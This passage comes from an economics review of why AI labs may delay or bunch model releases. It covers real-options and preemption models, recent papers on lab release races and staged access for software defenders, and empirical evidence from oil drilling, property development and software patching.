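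The result also makes clusters harder to interpret. Earlier research on cash machines and supermarket scanners found that firms adopted these technologies sooner once a rival had, and took this as evidence of spillovers. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that preemption alone could explain this pattern.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, combines preemption with option value. Two firms can each start research aimed at the same patent, whose value keeps changing. Once a firm starts, it may make the discovery at any moment, so starting first gives it an advantage. But starting also makes waiting less valuable to its rival, which then responds sooner. Each firm may therefore hold back for fear of starting a race.

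If both firms hold back, they eventually start together, later than a firm with no rival would. Weeds describes the result as a sudden burst of activity after long stagnation, and compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

Uncertainty helps determine which outcome occurs. Suppose interest is 4%, the patent's value has no trend, and a firm needs five years on average to make the discovery. Weeds's equations then give these results:

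- **At 20% volatility,** a firm with no rival would start when the patent was worth 2.4 times the cost of the research. Two rivals cannot hold out for that long. One starts at about 1.3 times the cost, and the other follows at 2.9 times.
- **At 60% volatility,** a firm with no rival would wait until the patent was worth 7.6 times the cost. Two rivals can both wait until it is worth 14 times the cost and then start together.

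Joint waiting is also more likely when interest rates are higher and when discovery takes longer, because a longer discovery time makes a head start worth less. If discovery comes almost immediately after a firm starts, the option value disappears, and the first firm starts as soon as the patent is worth more than the cost of the research.

This gives the option account a possible link between uncertainty and bursts, but a fragile one. Whenever joint waiting is possible in this model, a race with separate starting dates is possible too. Weeds argues that firms should settle on joint waiting because both do better that way, but a firm that expects its rival to stop waiting has good reason to move first. With more than two labs, each would have to trust several others to keep waiting.

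The burst is also wasteful. If one owner controlled both research projects in the model, it would start one early and the other much later, which would keep the option to expand. Labs that released together because they feared one another would similarly lose the chance to learn from one another's launches.

Weeds notes that in Steven Grenadier's 1996 model of property development, developers build at the same time only if demand is high enough at the start. The model also allows a building boom while demand is falling, because each developer fears that a rival will take the remaining tenants. If labs behaved the same way, a weakening market could set off a rush of releases.

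### Waiting for a boom

Firms may also hold back inventions until customers have more money to spend. *Implementation Cycles* (Shleifer 1986) models an economy in which firms in different industries invent at different times but introduce their inventions together, when demand is high. Demand is high because so many firms are introducing inventions at once.

Suppose a new product earns a profit for only one year before imitators copy it. It would earn 60 in a quiet year or 100 in a boom, and the firm values next year's money at 80% of this year's. If the firm expects a boom next year, it waits, because the boom profit is worth 80 today, more than the 60 it would earn now. It would also wait two years for a boom (worth 64), but not three (worth 51). If firms expect no boom, each introduces its product immediately and no boom occurs. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling.

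This argument depends on imitation. If a firm's profits lasted, it would lose nothing by introducing its product now, because it could also sell during the boom.

*Co-movement, Capital and Contracts* (Francois and Lloyd-Ellis, 2003) lists several weaknesses of Shleifer's model. The model allows many different cycles, so its predictions are imprecise. It also assumes that imitation costs nothing, and it fails if firms can make goods cheaply before the boom and store them until demand rises. In other work, Francois and Lloyd-Ellis replace imitation with the risk that a better product will make the invention obsolete, and they still find clusters.

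Two of these changes fit AI fairly well. New models quickly make old ones obsolete, and a lab cannot produce a hosted model's answers months before customers ask for them. But the assumption about demand fits AI labs poorly. Shleifer's firms sell different goods, so one firm's success gives other firms' customers more to spend. AI labs sell close substitutes, and a lab that launches in the same week as a rival probably loses sales and attention. The mechanism seems more likely to apply to firms in many industries that build products on AI than to the labs themselves.

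Uncertainty can also prevent this kind of burst. In *Implementation Cycles in the New Economy*, Scaramozzino, Vulkan and Temple extend Shleifer's model to an economy whose long-run growth rate is uncertain. They find that firms may introduce inventions earlier because delay has become risky, temporarily ending the cycle of booms.

### Bunching without option value

Labs can release models at about the same time even if none of them has held anything back. If several labs receive a new generation of chips in the same quarter and take about equally long to train models on them, the models will be ready nearly together. A new law can have a similar effect if labs hurry to release before it takes effect.

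Delays caused by event calendars are harder to classify. A model that a lab finishes in March and launches at a conference in May has a holding period, but the delay has no option value if the launch date is fixed.

Announcements may also cluster without any new AI releases. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* presents a model in which bad market news prompts firms to disclose their own information immediately, while good news makes them slower to do so. Several labs might therefore report safety problems in the same week.

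Release dates alone cannot separate these causes. The table lists other evidence that could help.

| Mechanism | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| A shared doubt is settled | Several labs release finished models soon after the same outside news |
| Fixed cost per release | One lab makes large jumps, which become larger and rarer when releases cost more |
| Learning from a rival | Labs follow soon after a successful release but cancel or delay after a failed one |
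| Race for second place | Two or more labs release early and together, and the last lab comes much later |
| Fear of starting a race | Labs hold profitable models for a long time, then release together without outside news |
| Waiting for a boom | Firms in different industries launch finished products when demand rises |
| Shared chips | Models come out soon after they are finished, at a similar interval after the chips arrive |
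| Event or legal deadline | Releases gather around a date known in advance, whatever the labs have learned |

Chance also produces clusters. Suppose five labs each release three models a year on random, unconnected dates. The probability that a particular fortnight contains three or more releases is only about 2%, but the probability that at least one of the year's 26 fortnights does is about 42%.

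## Economic models of when AI labs release

Economists developed most of the models described so far to explain factories, patents and buildings. Since late 2025, several papers have applied similar reasoning to AI labs, with conflicting results. One predicts quiet spells followed by jumps. Another predicts a race that continues even when the danger is enormous, while a third finds that labs may race or wait too long, depending on the risk. A fourth is about who should get a dangerous model first.

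### One lab with two kinds of update

*Real Option AI*, by the economist Sebastian Buhai, distinguishes between patches, which are small, reversible updates such as a price cut, and pivots, which are larger, costlier changes such as a new base model. The lab also chooses how often to publish test results and safety reports.

The lab privately tracks a score that combines its technical position and reputation. The score fluctuates randomly, and the lab ignores small movements because every update has a fixed cost. If the score falls to a lower trigger, the lab pays for a patch that immediately moves it to a target. If the score rises to an upper trigger, the lab pays for a pivot that moves it to a different target.

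Suppose a patch costs 1 and a pivot costs 6, and the business is worth 20 at the patch target and 25 at the pivot target. The lab patches when a falling score reduces the business's value to 19, because paying 1 to reach 20 leaves it no worse off. It pivots at the upper trigger, where the business is again worth 19 and paying 6 raises its value to 25. Between the triggers the business is worth more than 19, so the lab does nothing.

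The quiet periods occur because the lab controls publication. Customers adopt the product once their opinion of it is high enough. Their opinion changes smoothly between publications and jumps up or down at each one.

For example, suppose customers rate the product 78 out of 100 and will adopt it at 80. Their rating is already rising, and in the simplest version of the model it might reach 80 in about five weeks. If the lab publishes a test result that is equally likely to raise or lower the rating by 5 points, a good result brings immediate adoption, but a bad one delays it to almost 16 weeks. Publishing raises the average wait from five weeks to about eight, so the lab is better off not publishing. If the rating were 50, the average wait would be about 48 weeks with or without publication, so the lab would have no reason to withhold the result.

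The lab also stops publishing when its score is close to either trigger. Updating and waiting are worth almost the same there, so the lab might otherwise hesitate or choose at random, which wastes value. In the model, not publishing removes the jumps in public opinion that could sustain this hesitation, so the lab acts exactly at the trigger, and outsiders see a lull followed by a sudden change.

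The equations don't fit this story perfectly. A pivot begins at the top of the lab's range and ends inside it, so it lowers the score. A new base model would normally raise capability, so the score can't be a simple measure of capability.

Buhai lists five signs that researchers could look for, and what would count against each.

| Predicted sign | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Before a major release, the lab publishes less and its published results vary less; both measures jump at the release | Publication stays level or rises before the release |
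| Published performance settles at one level after patches and another after major releases | Results cluster around a single level |
| Debt does not affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse | Indebted labs time such patches differently |
| Patches come in a run after a major release, but not before it | Patches are equally common before and after |
| Adoption jumps more sharply when the lab was quieter beforehand | Adoption rises in the same way however quiet the lab was |

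The paper specifies the data and the statistical tests but does not run the tests. It proposes monthly counts of a lab's own posts, model cards and release notes, excluding leaks and press coverage. Even if researchers found the dip before a release and the run of patches after it, ordinary software practice could explain both. Marketing teams save results for launch day, and a large launch usually creates bugs to fix. If the prediction about debt were confirmed, that result would be harder to explain in another way.

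The model also assumes that labs announce their quiet periods, so customers learn nothing from the silence itself. If a lab went quiet without announcing it, customers might suspect bad results, and the silence could delay adoption instead of protecting it. Buhai leaves hidden schedules and competition between several firms for later work. The model can therefore explain why one lab's releases bunch together, but not why two labs would release in the same month.

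Buhai suggests that regulators could allow quiet periods that are short, announced in advance, limited in total and staggered across firms. Buhai also warns that silence across the whole industry would reduce welfare, although a model of one firm cannot establish this. Staggering the quiet periods would probably also spread out the major releases that end them.

The other proposal is to certify that labs can roll back their systems, using tests such as how long a rollback takes. The argument for it is mainly financial. A lab in debt may put off a costly pivot, and in the model the resulting loss is at most the expected cost, in today's money, of a new owner changing the system after a default. Easier rollback reduces that cost. It would also reduce the harm from a flawed release, and the earlier single-lab example showed that reducing this harm can remove most of the reason to wait.

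### A race in which everyone shares the loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a revised version of *The Suicide Region*, studies two rivals that could each deploy AGI. Its central claim is that the size of a catastrophe does not affect the race if both rivals would suffer it equally.

The rival that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

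Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the value of AGI if it is safe.
- π (pi) is the probability that it is safe.
- S is the follower's share of the value.
- D is the loss that each rival suffers if the AGI is unsafe.
- I is the cost of deploying it.

Both payoffs contain the term (1 − π)D, because the follower suffers the catastrophe even though it deployed nothing. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the point at which leading becomes better than following, this term cancels. The result is the preemption threshold:

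V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

The survival threshold is the value at which the leader expects to break even after counting its own share of the catastrophe. Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives:

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the probability of safety is 0.8 and deployment costs 1. The table also gives the threshold that would be best for the two rivals together, which counts D twice.

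| | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Survival threshold | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Best threshold for both rivals together | 6.25 | 11.25 |

If AGI is worth 2 and D is 10, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2. If D is 20, they expect to lose 3.4 and 4. In both cases leading is better by 0.6, so each rival wants to deploy first even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D doubles its width, from 2.5 to 5. (Tan's proposition about the widening subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is correct.)

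This result depends on what a lab expects to happen if it holds back. Tan compares leading with following a rival that deploys now. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 1.4. Tan notes that cooperation is stable in a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes choices made before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate.

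But labs are rarely certain what a rival will do. Suppose a lab believes that, if it holds back, its rival will deploy with probability q and otherwise nobody will. With S = 0, the threshold for deploying becomes:

[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π

The catastrophe term now cancels only if q is exactly 1. If q is 0.5, doubling D from 10 to 20 raises the threshold from 2.5 to 3.75. Even if q is 0.9, the same doubling raises it from 1.5 to 1.75. The finding that danger cannot slow a race therefore holds only if each side treats the other's deployment as inevitable.

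Tan also never calculates the value of the option to wait. The value of AGI follows the same kind of random path as a project in the earlier investment models, but volatility does not appear in either threshold. Tan leaves pricing the option to future research. The paper assumes that safety improves with research time. Under its formula, a lab at 80% safety would need about 43% more research time to reach 90%. But Tan compares leading and following at a single moment, so neither side can gain this improvement by waiting.

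Suppose waiting one period would raise a lab's own chance of safety from 80% to 90%. AGI is worth 5, the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 10, and the other figures are unchanged. Deploying now is worth 1. Waiting is worth 2.5 if the rival stays out, but the lab expects to lose 2 if the rival deploys first. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of the rival deploying first is below one third. If D is 20, this limit rises to about 45%. Here, a larger potential catastrophe makes waiting more attractive because waiting reduces the lab's chance of causing it.

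Becoming safer can also give a lab a reason to hurry. If a lab believes its system is safer than its rival's, it sees an extra benefit in deploying first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the lab puts its own safety at 80% and its rival's at 75%, its preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to about 0.63 when D is 10, and to zero when D is 20. If the figures are reversed, the lab should be more willing to let the rival lead. The catastrophe therefore leaves the threshold unchanged only when the rivals are equally safe. If each lab overestimates its own safety, as competitors often do, a larger D speeds both up.

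Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules about liability or sharing the prize. That follows if the disaster only raises estimates of D. If it also cut the estimated probability of safety from 0.8 to 0.4, the preemption threshold would double to 2.5. The size of the danger matters more in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in this model the race can last forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

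Tan proposes changing the payoffs by either imposing a private liability of 2D on the leader or guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. With D at 10, a liability of 20 or a share of 40% would raise the preemption threshold to 6.25, the level that is best for the two rivals jointly. In the equation, the leader pays the liability only if its AGI is unsafe, but under the proposal it would post money in advance and forfeit it for any deployment without a safety certificate. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller sum would still discourage early deployment.

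The game ends when one side deploys, so the model predicts a single premature release rather than a burst of releases. In the winner-takes-all case, the follower would gain nothing by releasing afterward.

### Two labs whose models may share a flaw

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes two labs that each have a finished model and can learn more about whether it is safe. Each lab can release its model now, release it one period later or never release it. Releasing a model shows whether it is safe, and the lab can withdraw an unsafe one before the next period. A lab that waits can run a private beta test, which catches some unsafe models and never flags a safe one. Because the labs build their models in similar ways, if one model is flawed, the other is more likely to be flawed too.

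The lab that releases first keeps more than half the market if its model is safe and the other lab follows. The paper focuses on cases where a release would lose money on average if the labs could sell for only one period, because otherwise both would release immediately and competition would not change the outcome.

The table gives payoffs calculated from the paper's equations for an extreme case, in which either both models have the flaw or neither does. A lab with no competitor earns 100 per period from a safe model and loses 100 from a flawed one. Labs that release together split gains and losses equally. A lab that releases first keeps 75% of later sales. The two periods count equally.

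| Chance of a flaw | Flaws each test catches | Each lab's payoff if both release now | Payoff from releasing alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | Each lab's payoff if both wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | 17.5 | 23.8 | 11.3 | 19.8 | Both release now |
| 58% | 95% | 13.0 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 18.2 | Both release now or both wait |
| 61% | 70% | 8.5 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 3.9 | One releases now |
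| 65% | 70% | 2.5 | −3.8 | 8.8 | 0.9 | Both wait |
| 80% | 95% | −20.0 | −45.0 | 5.0 | 6.1 | Both wait |

When the chance of a flaw is 55%, each lab earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Yet if both waited and tested, each would earn 19.8 instead of 17.5. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

At 58%, a lab prefers to wait if it expects its rival to wait (18.2 against 15.5) and to release if it expects its rival to release (13.0 against 10.5). Both labs waiting and both labs releasing are stable outcomes, so two labs can race simply because each expects the other to. The paper describes this as a race driven by fear of missing out, and finds that it can occur even when the labs' flaws are unrelated.

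In this model, a rival's release encourages a lab to release too, partly because the two labs then split the users evenly, which halves each lab's expected loss from a flaw. As with the small trial release discussed earlier, this holds only if flaws harm users one at a time.

The result changes at 65%, where the test catches only 70% of flaws. The labs would earn the most in total by releasing now and learning from the public, but each prefers to let the other take the risk, so both wait and earn 0.9 each instead of 2.5. The same free-riding delayed the first release in the earlier example of labs with a shared flaw. At 80%, a release is so likely to fail that both labs wait, which also earns them the most in total.

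Choi and colleagues find the same order when they allow flaws to be imperfectly related. If the first lab gets a 75% share and a flawed model costs as much as a safe one earns, racing can occur when the chance of a flaw is between 50% and 60%, and too little early release can occur between 60% and about 73%. Above that, competition causes no distortion. Within each range, the problem arises only for some combinations of test accuracy and how closely the flaws are related, so a lab facing a 55% risk will not always race.

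Shared flaws make a race more likely. Suppose tests are perfect and the chance of a flaw is 55%. A lab that releases alone now expects to lose 10 in the first period. The later benefit of its head start is worth about 5 if the two models' flaws are unrelated and about 11 if they are identical, enough to outweigh the loss. A head start matters only if both models turn out to be safe and compete for the same customers, and both are more likely to be safe when their flaws are correlated.

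"Too little" here means less than would maximise the labs' combined profit. The best amount for society may differ, because the labs bear only part of the harm and receive only part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues find that when the wider harm is large and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither lab releases in the first period, so free-riding between labs would be useful. They suggest setting liability so that labs bear harms and receive benefits in the same proportion, and weakening the advantage of going first, for instance by supporting open models. Since fear of missing out could still cause a race, they also see a case for direct regulation.

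In this model, labs release together immediately if they race, including out of fear of missing out, and may release together later if both wait. In the 65% case, there is about a 41% chance that both tests find nothing and both labs release in the second period, a 27% chance that only one lab releases, and a 32% chance that neither does. When one lab releases first, as at 61%, the other follows a period later only if the first model proves safe.

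The later burst occurs partly because the model has only two possible release dates, so labs that wait and then pass their tests must release at the same time. In reality, one lab might finish testing in March and the other in June. Fudenberg and Tirole's model of technology adoption and Weeds's model of research let firms act at any moment, so they are better guides to whether rivals would choose the same date.

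### Giving defenders the model first

The models so far treat a release as a single event for all outsiders. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) consider an AI model that can both repair and attack software. A lab chooses when defenders and attackers each get access, and the two sides then race to fix or exploit the same security flaws.

Attackers have fewer steps to complete than defenders. They must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Software researchers usually give defenders a head start by telling the vendor about a flaw privately and waiting, typically 90 days, before publishing it. Defenders lose that head start if attackers can use AI to find the flaw themselves.

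Suppose only a new model can find a particular flaw. The model takes four days to find the flaw and two days to write either a patch or an attack. Testing the patch takes another 10 days, and installing it takes 30. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers are ready on day 6 and users are protected on day 46, which leaves users exposed for 40 days. A faster model doesn't shorten the exposure, because testing and installation still take 40 days. If defenders get the model 30 days before attackers, the exposure falls to 10 days.

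Keeping the model from everyone would not produce this benefit, because defenders could not use it either. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from the difference between the two sides' capabilities, not from the level they share. They find that giving defenders early access is best for both defenders and the lab across the range of capabilities they consider. They cite the example of Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

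A head start stops helping defenders once attackers can exploit the flaw without the new model. When defenders ship a patch, attackers can compare the old and new software to locate the flaw. In the example, the patch ships on day 16. If attackers with older tools need ten days to work backwards from it, they will be ready by day 26 even without the new model. Extending the head start beyond 26 days then adds nothing for this flaw, while the lab keeps losing revenue. The best length balances the benefit to defenders against that loss.

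The model is deliberately cautious in assuming that attackers care only about causing damage, which overstates how often real ones would attack. It is less cautious in letting defenders see exactly how far the attackers have got, which makes defenders stronger than they would be in practice. The capability figures are estimates from a panel of language models, not direct measurements. The lab's payoff also includes the defenders' welfare, which gives it more reason to offer the window than a commercial lab that bore none of the harm from attacks.

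Defenders also keep their head start only while attackers lack an equally capable model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) extends the analysis to include attackers who can use a substitute model, the share of defenders who get access, and whether those defenders deploy their repairs. If another lab publicly releases an equally capable model ten days into a 30-day window, the remaining 20 days may do little to protect defenders. A burst of releases by different labs could therefore remove the protection that each lab had planned separately.

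### When the assumptions lead to waiting or racing

The papers make different assumptions about whether a lab can undo a release, how it learns and what it gains by going first.

| Model | Can the lab undo a release? | How does waiting help? | What does going first bring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real Option AI* | Yes for a patch, with difficulty for a pivot | The lab avoids paying for an update too soon | Nothing, because there is one lab |
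| Tan | No | Safety research continues, but the comparison ignores the gain | Almost the entire prize |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes, after one period | The lab can test its model or watch its rival | A larger share of later sales |
| Landolt and colleagues | No | Defenders can repair software | Nothing, because there is one lab |

In Choi and colleagues' model, labs facing a 55% chance of a flaw race to release if the first lab keeps 75% of later sales, but not if it keeps only 55%. With the smaller share, releasing alone is worth 14.8 to a lab, less than the 19.8 it gets if both wait. If its rival releases, a lab still does better by waiting, which is worth 20.3, than by releasing too, which is worth 17.5.

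Making the release irreversible also stops this race. If a flawed model did the same damage again in the second period, each lab would expect to lose 10 if both released now, while a lab that waited as the other released would expect to gain 11.3. An early release is a worthwhile experiment here because the lab can withdraw the model.

If tests catch 70% of flaws instead of 95%, both labs still release immediately, but waiting together is worth only 8.5 to each, so releasing early is also their most profitable joint choice. Better testing makes waiting more valuable, but it may not be enough to make competitors wait.

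In Tan's model, labs race even though release is irreversible, because holding back does not protect a lab from a catastrophe caused by its rival. In Choi and colleagues' model, a lab bears losses only from flaws in its own release and can avoid them by waiting. A lab deciding whether to publish downloadable weights could be in either position. If the main danger is a lawsuit over its own model, irreversibility gives it a strong reason to wait. But waiting does little to protect it from a disaster that would affect everyone if it is sure that an equally risky rival will publish next week.

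## Evidence on waiting and bunching from other industries

Economists have tested these theories on older industries, especially oil, that have better records than AI. A company cannot recover the cost of a dry well, and regulators record when each company drilled and what it found.

### Do firms wait when they are less certain?

Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, studied oil drilling in Texas. Kellogg measured uncertainty about the oil price over time using the prices of oil options, which cost more when traders expect bigger price swings. Companies drilled less when expected volatility rose.

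Many theories predict that uncertainty discourages drilling, so Kellogg also tested the size of the effect by modelling a company that picks its drilling dates to maximise profit. Real companies cut back by about as much as the modelled company did. A company that ignored changes in volatility would have lost a significant amount of money. Expected volatility also explained drilling better than past price swings did, which suggests that companies were looking ahead and not just reacting to recent prices. Weekly counts of US oil rigs since 2012, when fracking was already widespread, show a similar response.

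Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen (2007), in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, measured the uncertainty facing British manufacturers by the swings in their share prices. They found that firms at the upper quartile of uncertainty typically adjust their investment half as much in the first year after a change in demand as firms at the lower quartile. If higher demand leads a firm at the lower quartile to invest an extra £10 million that year, a similar firm at the upper quartile would invest an extra £5 million.

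Such caution may also have causes other than option value. In lecture slides, Bloom also lists risk aversion, difficulty raising money and pessimism about unknown odds. Uncertainty can even encourage investment, because bankruptcy limits how much a firm's owners can lose but not how much they can gain.

Evidence from property development helps to separate option value from risk aversion. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, studied 1,214 condominium projects in Vancouver. When the volatility of returns rose by one standard deviation, developers became 13% less likely to start building, about the same effect as a 9% fall in prices. But where a project had many potential competitors nearby, risk unrelated to the wider market no longer caused delay. This is easier to explain if developers were waiting to learn, since a competitor could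 take their buyers in the meantime, than if they disliked risk, which having more competitors would give them no reason to mind less.

This result fits one step in Steven Grenadier's model of building booms, in which developers stop waiting because they fear losing tenants to rivals. The result does not show that a rush of building follows. Overbuilding could also happen simply because large buildings take years to finish, so many developers can respond to the same high rents before any of the new space reaches the market.

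### What happens when the uncertainty passes

If firms postpone projects during an uncertain period, they should catch up afterwards. Bloom (2009), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, looked for this pattern in monthly US data from 1962 to 2008. He identified 17 jumps in stock-market volatility, after events such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. On average, industrial production fell by about 1% within four months of a jump and rebounded from the seventh month.

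Bloom explains the rebound with a model in which firms hire and invest only when business is good enough, much like a lab with a release threshold. A jump in uncertainty raises the firms' threshold. In the model, when uncertainty doubles, wages would have to fall by 25% to keep firms as willing to hire as before. The shock fades quickly, with half of it gone after two months, and firms then fill the jobs they had left open.

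This rebound is the closest parallel in the economic evidence to a burst of held-back AI releases, but in the simulation, waiting alone did not raise employment above its long-run trend. Employment did rise above the trend for a while after the rebound, and to find out why, Bloom separated firms' expectations from the conditions they actually met. When firms only expected more volatility, employment fell, and a burst of hiring then returned it to its trend. It rose above the trend only when business conditions actually became more volatile, because more firms then crossed their hiring thresholds.

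Suppose AI labs together release four models a month, and then a legal dispute stops all releases for three months. When the dispute ends, the labs release the 12 models they held back along with that month's usual four. Outsiders see 16 releases in one month, but the labs would have released the same number over the four months without the dispute.

Events that create uncertainty usually bring bad news too, and bad news could reduce production even if waiting had no value. Bloom therefore controlled for changes in share prices, and found similar results when he used only ten shocks from wars, oil crises and terrorism. The timing also helps to separate the two effects, because production took two to three years to fall and recover after a rise in interest rates, longer than after a rise in uncertainty. However, *Really Uncertain Business Cycles* (Bloom, Floetotto and colleagues, 2018) found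 that uncertainty alone could not explain how consumption changes over the business cycle, and that the model fitted better when bad news arrived at the same time. An AI accident that made labs pause would probably also reduce their expected earnings, so the rebound could be slower or smaller than the one in Bloom's simulation.

### Waiting for a neighbour to drill

Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, tested whether firms wait to learn from one another. They examined 2,255 leases that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979 for tracts in the Gulf of Mexico where nobody had drilled before. Only half of the tracts that companies explored produced enough oil or gas to sell. Neighbouring tracts often have similar geology, so one company's well could show others whether theirs were worth drilling. A company that had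 not started exploring within five years lost its lease.

The incentive to wait was strong. Hendricks and Porter estimate that drilling a tract was worth about $3.65 million on average, in 1972 dollars, and that waiting three months cost 1% of this, or $36,500. A well cost about $1.5 million and had a 50% chance of being dry. A company that saw its neighbour's result first could therefore save up to about $750,000 on average. Waiting was better if the neighbour had more than about a 5% chance of drilling in those three months.

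When two neighbours both reason this way, the balanced outcome is that each has about a 5% chance of drilling each quarter, for the same reason as in the earlier example of two labs with a shared flaw. The chance that both wait until the final quarter is about 15%.

The table shows the share of undrilled leases that companies started to drill in each year, calculated from the paper's counts. It groups leases by how many the government sold in the same area in the same year.

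| Year of the lease | Groups of 1–10 leases | Groups of more than 20 leases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 35% | 30% |

Companies drilled the most promising tracts early. The drilling rate then fell, but rose sharply as the leases neared expiry. The tracts that companies drilled in the fifth year were less likely to produce oil or gas, and those that did produce earned less. This fits the theory, since the owner of a doubtful tract gains most from seeing a neighbour's result. Companies never explored about 24% of the leases, although they had paid millions of dollars for many of them.

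Hendricks and Porter considered several other explanations:

- **Coordination:** Companies that planned their drilling together would have finished early in small groups, because one or two wells would have told them what they needed to know. The rise in the fifth year appears in small and large groups alike. Some companies may still have coordinated in the smallest groups, since drilling ended before the fifth year in about 65% of groups with up to ten leases.
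- **Differences between tracts:** If companies simply drilled the best tracts first, the rate would keep falling. This explains the early decline but not the later rise.
- **Oil and gas prices:** Companies could have been waiting for better prices, but prices barely changed after inflation for most of the period.

The direct evidence of learning is weaker. As time passed, a company's original bid became a poorer predictor of whether it would drill, and drilling nearby seemed to matter more. But successful wells nearby did not encourage drilling as clearly as Hendricks and Porter had expected. Steck (2022) found that learning to use fracking technology in North Dakota raised expected profits by 40%, but that the incentive to wait for others to learn first was too small to affect investment.

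The deadline could also explain much of the rise in the fifth year, because an owner whose lease is about to expire has to decide whether to drill, whatever it was waiting for. Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024), in *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, found that companies with shale leases in Louisiana also tended to drill just before their deadlines. In the Gulf, the government sold many leases on the same day, so different companies faced the same deadline.

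*Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* points out that researchers can rarely separate waiting to learn from other strategic motives, such as the advantage of going first. The study avoids much of this problem by examining infill wells, which companies drill after they have secured the rights to an area and drilled an initial well there. A neighbour's infill well gives a company information without taking any of that company's gas or oil. AI releases don't allow the same separation, because a rival's launch both provides information and takes customers.

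### Factories, software patches and films

Factory investment supports the idea that fixed costs lead firms to save up improvements. Doms and Dunne (1998), in *Capital Adjustment Patterns in Manufacturing Plants*, followed more than 12,000 US plants over 17 years. The average plant made about a quarter of its total investment in a single year, whereas an even spread would put about 6% in each year. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Power (1999), in *Machine Replacement and the Business Cycle*, found that the longer a plant had gone without a large investment, the more likely it was to make one. This is evidence against the bursts being random, but it doesn't show that plants were waiting for information.

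Bloom notes that hiring and investment at a single plant often stop completely for a time, while the totals for firms with many plants are much smoother. Bursts at separate plants tend to average out, and large upgrades at separate AI labs could do the same.

Software patches are closer to AI releases, because a vendor can publish one on any day and may want to react to what others do. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how quickly vendors fixed security flaws. Once a flaw became public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. The study accounted for severity, because serious flaws might be both disclosed and fixed faster.

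In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman and colleagues compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. Vendors released patches sooner when other companies had the same flaw, whether those companies were direct rivals or sold in other markets. Competition for customers cannot explain why companies in other markets had this effect. A likely reason is that any company's patch can help attackers find the flaw, which leaves the other companies' users exposed until they get a patch too. AI labs whose models share a weakness could face similar pressure to release fixes close together.

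Film releases, by contrast, cluster because each distributor wants the dates when most people go to the cinema, even though rivals want them too. *Not All Rivals Look Alike* (Einav, 2010) found that US distributors release too many films around big holiday weekends and could earn more in total by moving some of them a week or two. This clustering can happen without any uncertainty about the films, just as AI launches timed for a conference can cluster without any uncertainty about the models.

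### How AI models differ from wells and buildings

The finding most likely to apply to AI labs is that firms delay costly, irreversible steps when they become less certain of the result. It holds in studies of oil, manufacturing and property, and the Texas and Vancouver studies rule out some of the main alternative explanations. The size of the effect and the length of the delay are much less likely to apply to them.

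An AI model can lose much of its value within months, far faster than an oil tract does. In Hendricks and Porter's example, a three-month delay costs a company 1% of a tract's value. If it cost more than about 17%, the company would drill immediately, even if it knew that its neighbour was about to drill. A model loses value faster than this if its value halves in less than about 11 months. A lab with such a model, and stakes like those of an oil company, would therefore not wait for a rival's results. A lab might still wait if a flawed release could cost it far more, relative to its likely earnings, than a dry well costs an oil company.

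A lab can use a model before releasing it, but an oil company earns nothing from a tract it has not drilled. The lab could also use the model after release, so internal use reduces what it loses by waiting only if release would take something away, such as its exclusive use of the model or the chips it would then need for serving customers. Internal use can also reveal faults, so a lab can learn while it waits even if no rival releases anything. Long holding periods at AI labs are therefore weaker evidence of waiting for outside news than long delays on oil leases are.

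Because drilling is irreversible, Kellogg's results should apply better to downloadable weights than to hosted models, which a lab can withdraw.

The evidence on bunching depends even more on circumstances that AI labs may not share. A finished model has no equivalent of a five-year lease that expires on the same day as a rival's, so the rise in drilling before expiry is a poor guide to when labs will release their models. Bloom's rebound could occur among AI labs if one event made several of them pause and the uncertainty then passed quickly.

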